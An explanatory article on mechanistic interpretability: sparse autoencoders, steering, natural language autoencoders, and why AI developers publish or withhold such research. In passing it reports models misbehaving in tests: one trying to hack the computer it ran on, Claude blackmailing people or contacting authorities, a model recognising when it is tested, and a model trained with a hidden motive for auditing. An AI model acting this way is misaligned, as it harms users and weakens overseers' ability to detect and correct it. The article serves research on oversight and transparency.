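# Why AI developers publish mechanistic interpretability research, and what outsiders can check

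## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what does it mean to publish it?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Developers choose a structure and a body of text, and an automatic training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. The developers then have to find out what the adjusted numbers do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but the exact structure that grows is hard to predict or explain. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the main publishers of this research.

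### Weights, activations and features

Weights are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a particular input. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the neuron computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. If they are 1 and 4, it computes 2×1 − 1×4 = −2, and a common rule called ReLU turns any negative result into 0. The activation changed from 5 to 0 while the weights stayed the same. A language model repeats this sort of arithmetic across many neurons and layers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

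A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for a concept a person can name. Early work on image models found single neurons for features such as cars and wheels, but in language models, neurons and features mostly don't match one to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates a possible explanation with a toy model of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who studies only neuron 1 will be puzzled to find that it responds to both cats and chairs.

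Researchers call this packing superposition. The model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five invented features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each feature was rare, it stored more than two. Storing extra features causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but this does little harm when features are rare, since they seldom appear together.

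### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, whose weights they leave alone. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one point in the model. The SAE first computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each of many candidate features, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

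$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, meaning its particular mix of neurons, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$. Training sets the directions along with the encoder weights $W_e$ and the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$. It does so by minimising, on average over a large set of activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

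The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature the SAE switches on, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

The three-neuron toy example shows why the penalty matters. When the model processes text about a cat, its activations are (1, 1, 0). An SAE could rebuild them from two features, one for each active neuron, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use a single "cat" feature that points equally along neurons 1 and 2, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, but training favours the "cat" feature because its penalty is lower.

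Bricken and colleagues applied this recipe to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features, and gave most of their attention to a run with 4,096. Nothing in the formula measures whether a feature means anything to a person. The team looked for a single score that would tell them the SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and fell back on several rough indicators, one of which was reading through features by hand. They also put every feature online in a browsable interface, which lets readers form their own view of the labels. (Later work found many SAE features to be vaguer than their first labels suggested.)

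### Why steering is stronger evidence than correlation

One of the 4,096 features seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The correlation is strong, but the SAE learned from activations alone, so the feature could reflect a regularity in the text that has no effect on what the model does.

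Researchers can close much of the gap by steering a model, which means adding or removing a pattern in its activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature while the model read Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic characters. They then gave the model a string of numbers counting up from 1 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model's continuations changed as their interpretation of the feature predicted. The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei recounts that this made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

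An intervention can also show that the obvious explanation of a correlation is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's public report on the tests it ran on a model it is releasing). Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model tried to hack the computer it was running on. When they suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive rather than less, apparently because it had been using them to recognise a risk and hold back.

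Steering a model by holding a feature at an extreme value puts it in a state that ordinary text may never produce, so the result shows what the feature can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Removing a feature at its natural strength is a more modest and probably more informative test. Researchers now combine these interventions with other ways of reading a model, including Anthropic's 2026 Jacobian lens (J-lens), which estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to say.

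### Where the work appears

Much of the field's publishing style comes from Distill, an online machine-learning journal that specialised in interactive articles. In March 2020 it opened the Circuits thread with *Zoom In*, by a team at OpenAI. The aim was to study InceptionV1, an image model with about 10,000 neurons, more or less neuron by neuron. This work tended to produce short papers, each on one small family of features. Such papers were too narrow for most journals, so Distill published a series of them, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. It told readers to treat the contents as early and exploratory. Anyone could propose an article in an open chat channel. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

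The thread ran until April 2021. That July the editors of Distill announced a hiatus that became indefinite. They were volunteers who had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single submission, and they were burnt out. They also no longer believed that a journal was the right way to publish. Mentoring an author conflicted with deciding whether to accept the paper, and publishing the editors' own articles looked like favouritism, however good the articles were. The editors granted that journal review can catch errors and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, but they doubted that it was worthwhile for most papers. They expected self-publication to become the norm, with authors gathering comments informally beforehand.

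Chris Olah, who helped draft that statement, had led interpretability work at Google and OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with Amodei and others. In December 2021 the company put the argument into practice by launching its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, named after the transformer, the design behind modern language models. According to its introduction, the team would previously have submitted to Distill. The site opened with a long paper on the mathematics of small transformers, along with exercises, videos and notes on software. It now also carries informal bulletins, such as *Circuits Updates* (2026), in which Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

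Other work is published elsewhere, often in several places. Developers post short summaries on company blogs. Researchers upload papers to arXiv, a public repository that does not peer-review them, and many then submit them to conferences. Forums such as LessWrong host posts ranging from a reader's guide to *Zoom In* to a team's research agenda, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two papers on SAEs appeared within weeks of each other by different routes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was posted to arXiv in September 2023 and then went through review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic published its paper on its own site in October.

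### Who chooses the reviewers

In journal peer review, an editor chooses the reviewers. The *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) let authors recommend an editor for their anonymised paper, but that editor assigns at least three reviewers and can reject the paper outright. Members of the public may volunteer to review if the editor agrees. Some interpretability papers go through this process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many smaller groups, was posted on arXiv in January 2025 and appeared in TMLR that September. At Distill, an editor also chose the reviewers, and an outsider at arm's length did so when Distill's own editors had written the paper. Distill published the reviews of every paper it accepted.

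In invited commentary, a paper's authors ask outside experts for signed reviews and publish them with the paper. The format follows a "discussion article" that Distill ran in 2019, for which the journal invited the reviewers. On Anthropic's site the authors choose them, and for both *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity* they chose people with whom they had already discussed early results. These reviewers can't stop a paper from being published, and the authors may never invite a hostile expert.

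The commenters can still do more work than most journal referees. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, each reran some of the experiments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the smallest case exactly and found a kind of solution that Elhage and colleagues said they had not known was possible in that case. Commentary can also change a paper before release. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic's J-lens paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

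After a paper is released, anyone can review it by writing a forum post, rerunning the code or publishing a rebuttal, but nobody has to. A paper without critics may therefore be sound, or it may have had no careful readers. Where criticism appears also affects whether readers see it. Distill's moderators could display a serious unanswered objection in the margin of the article. A developer controls what appears on its own site, so readers may have to look for objections elsewhere.

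### Three things an outsider can check

Replication, in which other people test whether a finding holds, can target three different things. Success with one is weaker evidence about the others than it may seem.

The cleanest way to test whether a method finds what is really there is to try it on a case with a known answer. In their comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained an SAE on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The SAE recovered almost exactly those features. Their early results on a real language model, where nobody knew the answer, were inconclusive. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the same approach to test a later Anthropic method, which traces how features act on one another. To run such a test, an outsider needs a good description of the method, preferably with code, and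 any suitable model.

Outsiders can check a finding on a different model. Neel Nanda, a researcher from outside Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an openly available one-layer model for the comment section of *Towards Monosemanticity*. A significant fraction of the features made sense, as they had for Anthropic. But more than half of all the features hardly ever fired, and those were nearly identical to one another. The paper had reported a similar cluster and attributed it to the SAE's training. Nanda found the same direction when he trained from different random starting points, and suspected that it was something real in the model. Both explanations could be right, because the models were different.

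Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its own commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Testing this claim requires the model's weights or activations.

How closely outsiders can check a paper's claims depends on the model. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* are so small that anyone can retrain them, and the reruns at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the paper's own claims. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained its one-layer model on the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of its internal data, so that others could come close to rebuilding it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet as a closed model, which means outsiders can use it but cannot inspect its weights or activations. They can test the SAE method on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and may well find similar features there, but those experiments would not reveal whether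 Anthropic had mislabelled a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

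## Why do AI developers publish interpretability findings, and why do they hold some back?

AI developers publish interpretability research partly so that others can use and test it, and partly because publishing helps their reputation and hiring. They leave an unknown amount of safety research unpublished, often for lack of time and sometimes, it seems, for commercial reasons. Most of the evidence on both points concerns safety research in general rather than interpretability specifically.

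### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three kinds. One makes models generally more capable, one develops training methods that make them more helpful, honest and harmless, and one, which includes mechanistic interpretability, checks whether those methods worked. Anthropic generally doesn't publish the capability work because it doesn't want to speed up the field, but it tries to regularly release safety research that others working on AI will find useful.

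Anthropic's reasons for publishing interpretability research depend on how hard AI safety turns out to be. If the problem is hard but solvable, the company expects to contribute mainly by finding safe ways to train powerful models and sharing them with others. If nobody can solve it, Anthropic wants to gather evidence of that and warn others before someone builds a dangerous system. Interpretability would be useful in both cases. If researchers could reliably detect bad behaviour from a model's internal computations, they could use the method to improve training and, in the meantime, warn people not to deploy the model. Anthropic also hopes other developers will spend more on safety research if they see that it makes models more valuable to users.

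Amodei, writing two years later, emphasizes speed more. Models are improving quickly, and Anthropic aims to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thinks success is more likely if the whole scientific community works on it. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put in more resources, and says academics and independent researchers can do much of the work without huge computers. He appeals particularly to neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. He also wants governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test a model before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and everyone could see which were behaving more responsibly.

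OpenAI opened a blog in December 2025 for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions. The introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook where OpenAI's researchers can post ideas that are unfinished, narrow, or changing too quickly to write up in full. OpenAI hopes that posting them early will bring in feedback, and argues that advanced AI will be safe only if the entire field makes progress together.

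OpenAI made a similar argument in September 2026, when it promised to report its models' misbehaviour sooner, even if it had not fully fixed the problem. It said the examples might help other developers recognise problems as their own systems reached similar abilities, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company set deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with longer for complex ones.

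In December 2025, Google DeepMind released what Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. DeepMind compares the tools to a microscope and suggests using them to look for differences between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state. The company would have little reason to release them unless it expected outsiders to find something with them.

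### Would sharing among companies be enough?

Some of these aims don't require publication. If the largest developers agreed to share their interpretability findings with each other in confidence, they could use them as well as published ones, and perhaps better, because the sender could include details of its own models that it would never make public. This would go a long way towards Anthropic's aim of spreading safe training methods, provided the recipients paid attention. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the company never discusses whether or why other developers would take notice of its safety work, and the same doubt applies to private sharing.

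Confidential sharing would do less for progress across the field, because it would exclude the academics and independent researchers whom Amodei wants to attract. They would also lose track of what the companies were working on. Outsiders may then duplicate a company's work, or neglect an obvious question because they assume some company is already studying it, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post by a participant in the research training programme MATS.

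Critics can begin correcting errors in private. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reran experiments from *Toy Models of Superposition* as invited commenters, and they could have done the same under a confidentiality agreement. But such an agreement may limit what critics can tell anyone else. The evaluation group METR (2026) worked under one when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI may not have changed anything important in METR's public account, but its communications and legal team had to approve the account.

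Assessors' freedom to publish their findings matters most for public trust. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. An assessor can report a blind spot privately, but the public has little reason to trust a test unless the tester is free to report bad news.

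Two of the aims clearly need publication: warning the world about a danger, and recruiting students and neuroscientists. Sharing findings with three rivals in confidence wouldn't reach these audiences.

Companies already have a private channel for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities in a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A feature that represents deception, or a better way to train a sparse autoencoder, doesn't fit any of these very well. However, the Forum's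 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and "enhanced safety protocols", a phrase that could cover almost any safety method.

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. Outsiders can't tell how much it achieves. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* asked how many staff the Frontier Model Forum had, whom they answered to and what its workshops had changed, because some industry groups are just an easy way to get good publicity. The post's author conceded that the post should not have recommended the Forum without independently checking whether it worked. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, so its members were probably still holding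 some information back.

AI developers seem to cooperate most easily when it protects their revenue. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect rivals who train cheap imitations on their models' answers (carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). All three lose customers to such copies. Sharing a useful interpretability method with competitors doesn't protect a company's revenue in this way.

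Companies can also publish what they share with one another. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the findings of a pilot evaluation exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. In September 2026, the two companies were planning a joint standards body with Google, but its main job would be to set benchmarks for the safety promises the companies had already made in public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

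### Self-interest and the charge of advertising

Companies also publish because it benefits them. Amodei's essay and OpenAI's *Hello World* both point readers to job openings. Papers show prospective researchers what a team works on and how good it is, and a company that published nothing would find it harder to attract them. Outsiders who adopt a company's methods also find some of the faults in those methods and train some of the company's future recruits at their own expense.

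Publishing can improve a company's standing too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency and technical research. A good grade may help a company with customers and governments, though the index doesn't measure whether it does.

In the comments on the forum post *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, someone suggested that Google DeepMind start a similar site. A DeepMind researcher argued that a separate website isn't very useful to readers, and that its main value is to attach the company's brand to the work. The commenter then withdrew the suggestion. DeepMind's team mostly posts its informal interpretability updates directly on forums.

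Amodei also gives a commercial motive. Anthropic intends to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions, and he tells competitors who dislike the prospect to invest in interpretability themselves. It is hard to predict how this motive affects publication. A company that wants the field to grow will publish, but one that wants to sell interpretability may publish the basic science and withhold whatever makes the product work.

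Critics can go further and call published safety research a form of advertising. A similar charge has been made about OpenAI's economics research. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left the company, wrote in a parting message that his team was veering away from real research and acting like the company's propaganda arm, according to a Wired report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was releasing the technology and had to take responsibility for the results.

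Cunningham wasn't talking about interpretability, but the argument also applies there, and in its strongest form it holds even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose an interpretability team tries a method on ten problems and it works on three. If the company publishes only the three successes, readers will overestimate how well it understands its models and probably feel safer about them than they should. Other researchers could replicate all three results without learning about the seven failures.

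Defenders can answer that much of what companies publish is bad advertising. Anthropic reported that in tests Claude sometimes blackmailed people, or contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled many news articles vilifying Claude as a result, and thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another disagreed, having understood from the company's other marketing that it considered the behaviour desirable. But a third pointed out that the system card described the behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes", so Anthropic was not presenting it as a selling point there.

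The reply is reasonable but limited. Interpretability papers also report failures, such as the unsuccessful search for a single measure of quality in *Towards Monosemanticity*. But readers can't tell from published failures how many others a company left out. Candour can also improve a company's reputation. Financial Express linked OpenAI's incident reports to its efforts to build a strong foundation for a delayed stock market listing. Outsiders who can rerun an experiment needn't worry much about why the company published it, but they have no comparable way to check for papers it didn't publish.

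### What stays unpublished

The best-known account of this comes from Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025). *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes French-Owen as writing that many people at OpenAI work on safety, that most of this work "isn't published", and that the company should do more to get it out. French-Owen saw more focus on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) than on more theoretical ones such as models seeking power.

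Two OpenAI insiders then gave different accounts. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). He also described himself as an unusual case and warned that an average colleague attempting the same work might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, reported pushback on several projects that would have drawn attention to such risks. All three accounts could be true. French-Owen was describing all of OpenAI's safety work, while Gao meant a small part of it, and Adler may have worked on topics that worried the company more.

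In *On closed-door AI safety research*, an anonymous former OpenAI policy researcher says it became increasingly difficult to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. Another anonymous former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. At Google DeepMind, according to press reports, some "strategic" papers on generative AI must wait six months before publication.

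The post's author also asked two people at Anthropic. One said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but didn't publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of a release against misuse and commercial harm, and leaned towards publication. More recently, a lead researcher there described staff as "generally very free to publish things", though teams still asked whether a result was useful enough to justify the effort of writing it up.

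This evidence is weak because it comes from fewer than ten people, several of them anonymous, and hardly any of it is about interpretability. The two at Anthropic were describing their own employer. The author is confident that developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

Mundane reasons may well explain most of the withholding, and the author thinks so too. Writing a good paper takes time, and a company racing to release its next model may prefer its researchers to apply a finding internally first. Some work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper, even if they add up. *Announcing*, the post that introduced OpenAI's blog, gives some support to this view. The researcher who wrote it had joined the alignment team and found more safety research than expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the company's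 main site and had no other outlet. If the effort of writing papers is the main obstacle, outlets that require less of it, like this blog, should bring out a lot of unpublished work.

Strategic motives for withholding research are hard to prove, but *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several. A company might keep a technique to itself to remain "the only safe lab", or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might suppress a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would prompt people to ask why the company didn't use it. It might also keep quiet about a problem it can't solve, to avoid bad publicity. This last motive is probably the most relevant to interpretability. A company could publish a catalogue of features in an old model without embarrassment, but it might hesitate to announce that its current model conceals its intentions and that nobody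 knows how to stop it.

One commenter doubted that customers give companies much reason to hoard research on preventing catastrophes. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, whichever company they bought from, so a customer gains very little by choosing the vendor that poses slightly less risk. The commenter compared this to greenhouse gas emissions, where each company also cares too little about its own contribution. On this view, companies will mainly hoard methods that fix everyday failures, such as a model that cheats on customers' coding tasks. An interpretability tool that finds both everyday and catastrophic faults would be worth hoarding for its everyday uses, which would also keep its protection against catastrophe private.

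Companies also have some legitimate reasons to withhold findings. Details of a successful jailbreak could help criminals, and a preliminary result could cause a false alarm. Published descriptions of AI systems misbehaving may end up in the training text of later models and make those models more likely to misbehave in the same way. Some interpretability research may also help rivals build more capable models.

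In every case, an outsider sees only that there is no paper. To help tell the cases apart, the post proposes counting each company's safety papers and other papers over time. If a company kept publishing solutions at its usual rate but stopped publishing unsolved problems, lack of time would be a poor explanation.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

The self-driving car industry offers more systematic evidence. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with their companies' records of crashes and near-crashes. Sharing such records could make every company's cars safer. Sandhaus and colleagues cite earlier research in which object detectors trained on too few unusual situations scored as low as 12.8% on a measure of how many objects they find. Yet companies rarely share more than regulators require, which is often just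 general information such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. The datasets they release consist mostly of everyday driving.

Suitable tools for sharing data already exist, and Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies mainly lack an incentive to share. Crash data is expensive to prepare and reveals much about the models and systems a company uses to improve safety, so sharing it is politically difficult even between teams at the same company. The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a private asset that gives their company an edge, rather than as a public good. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one who called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

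AI developers make a similar distinction when they publish interpretability methods but keep the weights and activations of their commercial models secret. But a crash dataset is a costly asset that rivals could use immediately, while an interpretability paper often describes a general method, and its authors want credit for it. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that self-driving companies have to demonstrate safety before they can deploy, and that customers already demand it, so safety knowledge is directly worth money to these companies. Its author suspects this is why hoarding appeared earlier in that industry. If so, AI developers may become more secretive as customers and regulators start to demand proof of safety. Twelve interviews about crash records are not enough to establish how far this has already happened.

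Sandhaus and colleagues also propose remedies. Policymakers could separate the knowledge that others need for safety from the design details that a company may keep secret. Companies could put dangerous road situations on a shared virtual platform without revealing how their own models handle them. Universities could act as intermediaries. An AI developer could similarly publish an interpretability method and the cases where it failed, while keeping the model closed.

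### What changed in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this. Korbak said that talking to METR had been part of the job, and their open letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whatever the original purpose of OpenAI's published safety work, it had become useful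 for public relations, and the company cited its research on monitoring models and its alignment blog posts in a statement defending itself, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders can't judge who was right about the firings. The dispute involved secret information about architecture, meaning the structure of a model as opposed to its weights. Anthropic also keeps its architectures secret. When it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, according to the Hindustan Times. Such secrecy could become a serious obstacle for interpretability, because researchers usually have to describe a model's structure to explain what its parts do. The fired researchers had also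 warned OpenAI that some possible new architectures could make models harder to understand. If developers adopt such designs and keep them secret, they may be unable to publish detailed findings about their newest models even when they want to.

Interpretability expertise has also become much more valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks about OpenAI acquiring or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more details from The Information's reporting in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The talks took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating incidents that its models had caused. A senior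 manager at OpenAI suggested a price above $5 billion, more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Goodfire's managers decided that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

A price like that gives a company more reason to keep its interpretability methods private. If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI could have decided what Goodfire's researchers published. As an independent supplier, Goodfire could spread good methods among its customers without publishing them, unless confidentiality agreements prevent it.

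On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms. In its collaboration with OpenAI, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings as the work progresses. This looks a lot like contract work to Zvi. Apollo Research, another of the assessors, has promised two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The terms Zvi quotes for Goodfire include no such rule.

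## What do developers release, and what can an outsider check with each kind of release?

Suppose a developer reports that one feature in its closed model stands for deception. The feature was active in twenty conversations where the model lied and inactive in twenty where it told the truth, and amplifying it made the model lie more. The label could still be wrong. The feature might respond to something that often accompanies lies, such as talk of secrets. The researchers might have picked those forty conversations from a much larger set, or their code might have a bug. What the developer releases determines how much of this an outsider can check. The table ranks the kinds of release from least to most checkable.

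| Release | What a reader could test about the deception feature | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A paper on a closed model | Whether the reported evidence supports the label | The measurements, the choice of examples and the code |
| Prompts and data | Whether the lying and truthful conversations differ in some other way, and whether the public model also lies in them | Whether the feature was active when the researchers say it was |
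| Code for the method | Whether the code has bugs, and whether it can find a feature that the tester planted in a small model | The developer's own run, which may have used different code or settings |
| Trained tools for an open-weight model | Whether a similar feature in that model also responds to fiction, secrets or honest mistakes | Whether the closed model's feature has the same fault |
| An interactive demo | The same, for anyone with a browser | Anything the website doesn't let visitors change |
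| The studied model, with its tools | What activates that very feature, and what happens without it | How many features the researchers tried first, and whether other models have one like it |

A single release often combines several rows. Anthropic's May 2026 release of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) included something from every row except the last, so it shows what each of those rows adds.

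### A paper on a closed model

An NLA turns a model's activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a round trip. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, takes in the activations from a single point and writes a short explanation. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations. Write $h$ for the original activations, $\hat{h}$ for the rebuilt version and $\bar{h}$ for the average over many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both copies to bring $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible, and score the result as

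$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used these explanations to look for suspicions that Claude doesn't express, and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Outsiders would need privileged access from Anthropic to recompute these percentages.

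Outsiders can still look for faults in the reasoning. One commenter in instagraham's forum thread about the announcement objected that any reversible code would score well, even text that meant the opposite of what the activations encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in their formula requires the explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activations, so they rely on other evidence.

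One test used a couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it", which Opus 4.6 normally completes with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. A reader could conclude from the paper alone that the explanations carry some real meaning, but that some statements in them are false, since NLAs sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text.

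Some of the best evidence is the hardest for outsiders to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. Finding this cause in the data is good evidence that the explanations were right, but outsiders have neither the early version nor the data.

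### Prompts and data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also print many of their prompts, including one that is important for interpreting the results. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, so they first train it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for these summaries asks Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" as it reads a text. The researchers admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Without seeing it, a reader might take the thoughtful tone of the explanations as a discovery about Claude, when some of that tone probably comes from the prompt.

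Publishing the grading instructions also helps outsiders check a result. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation and set an AI auditor to find it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. Another Claude model judged whether each audit succeeded, using an older set of grading rules that the researchers had extended. They added a clause that gives credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The change may well be fair, but it favours tools that read internals, including NLAs. Readers can judge the clause for themselves, but they would need the full set of audit reports to measure how much it affected the result.

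Prompts also let outsiders try to reproduce a closed model's behaviour, although this doesn't always work. In one experiment, researchers told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number, and it answered 42. They found that the result didn't seem to replicate on the public API, the interface through which programmers use Claude, apparently because it depends on the exact text-generation settings. Someone who tested the twenty lying conversations from the deception example could have the same problem. If the public model told the truth, the original claim might be false, or the settings might be different.

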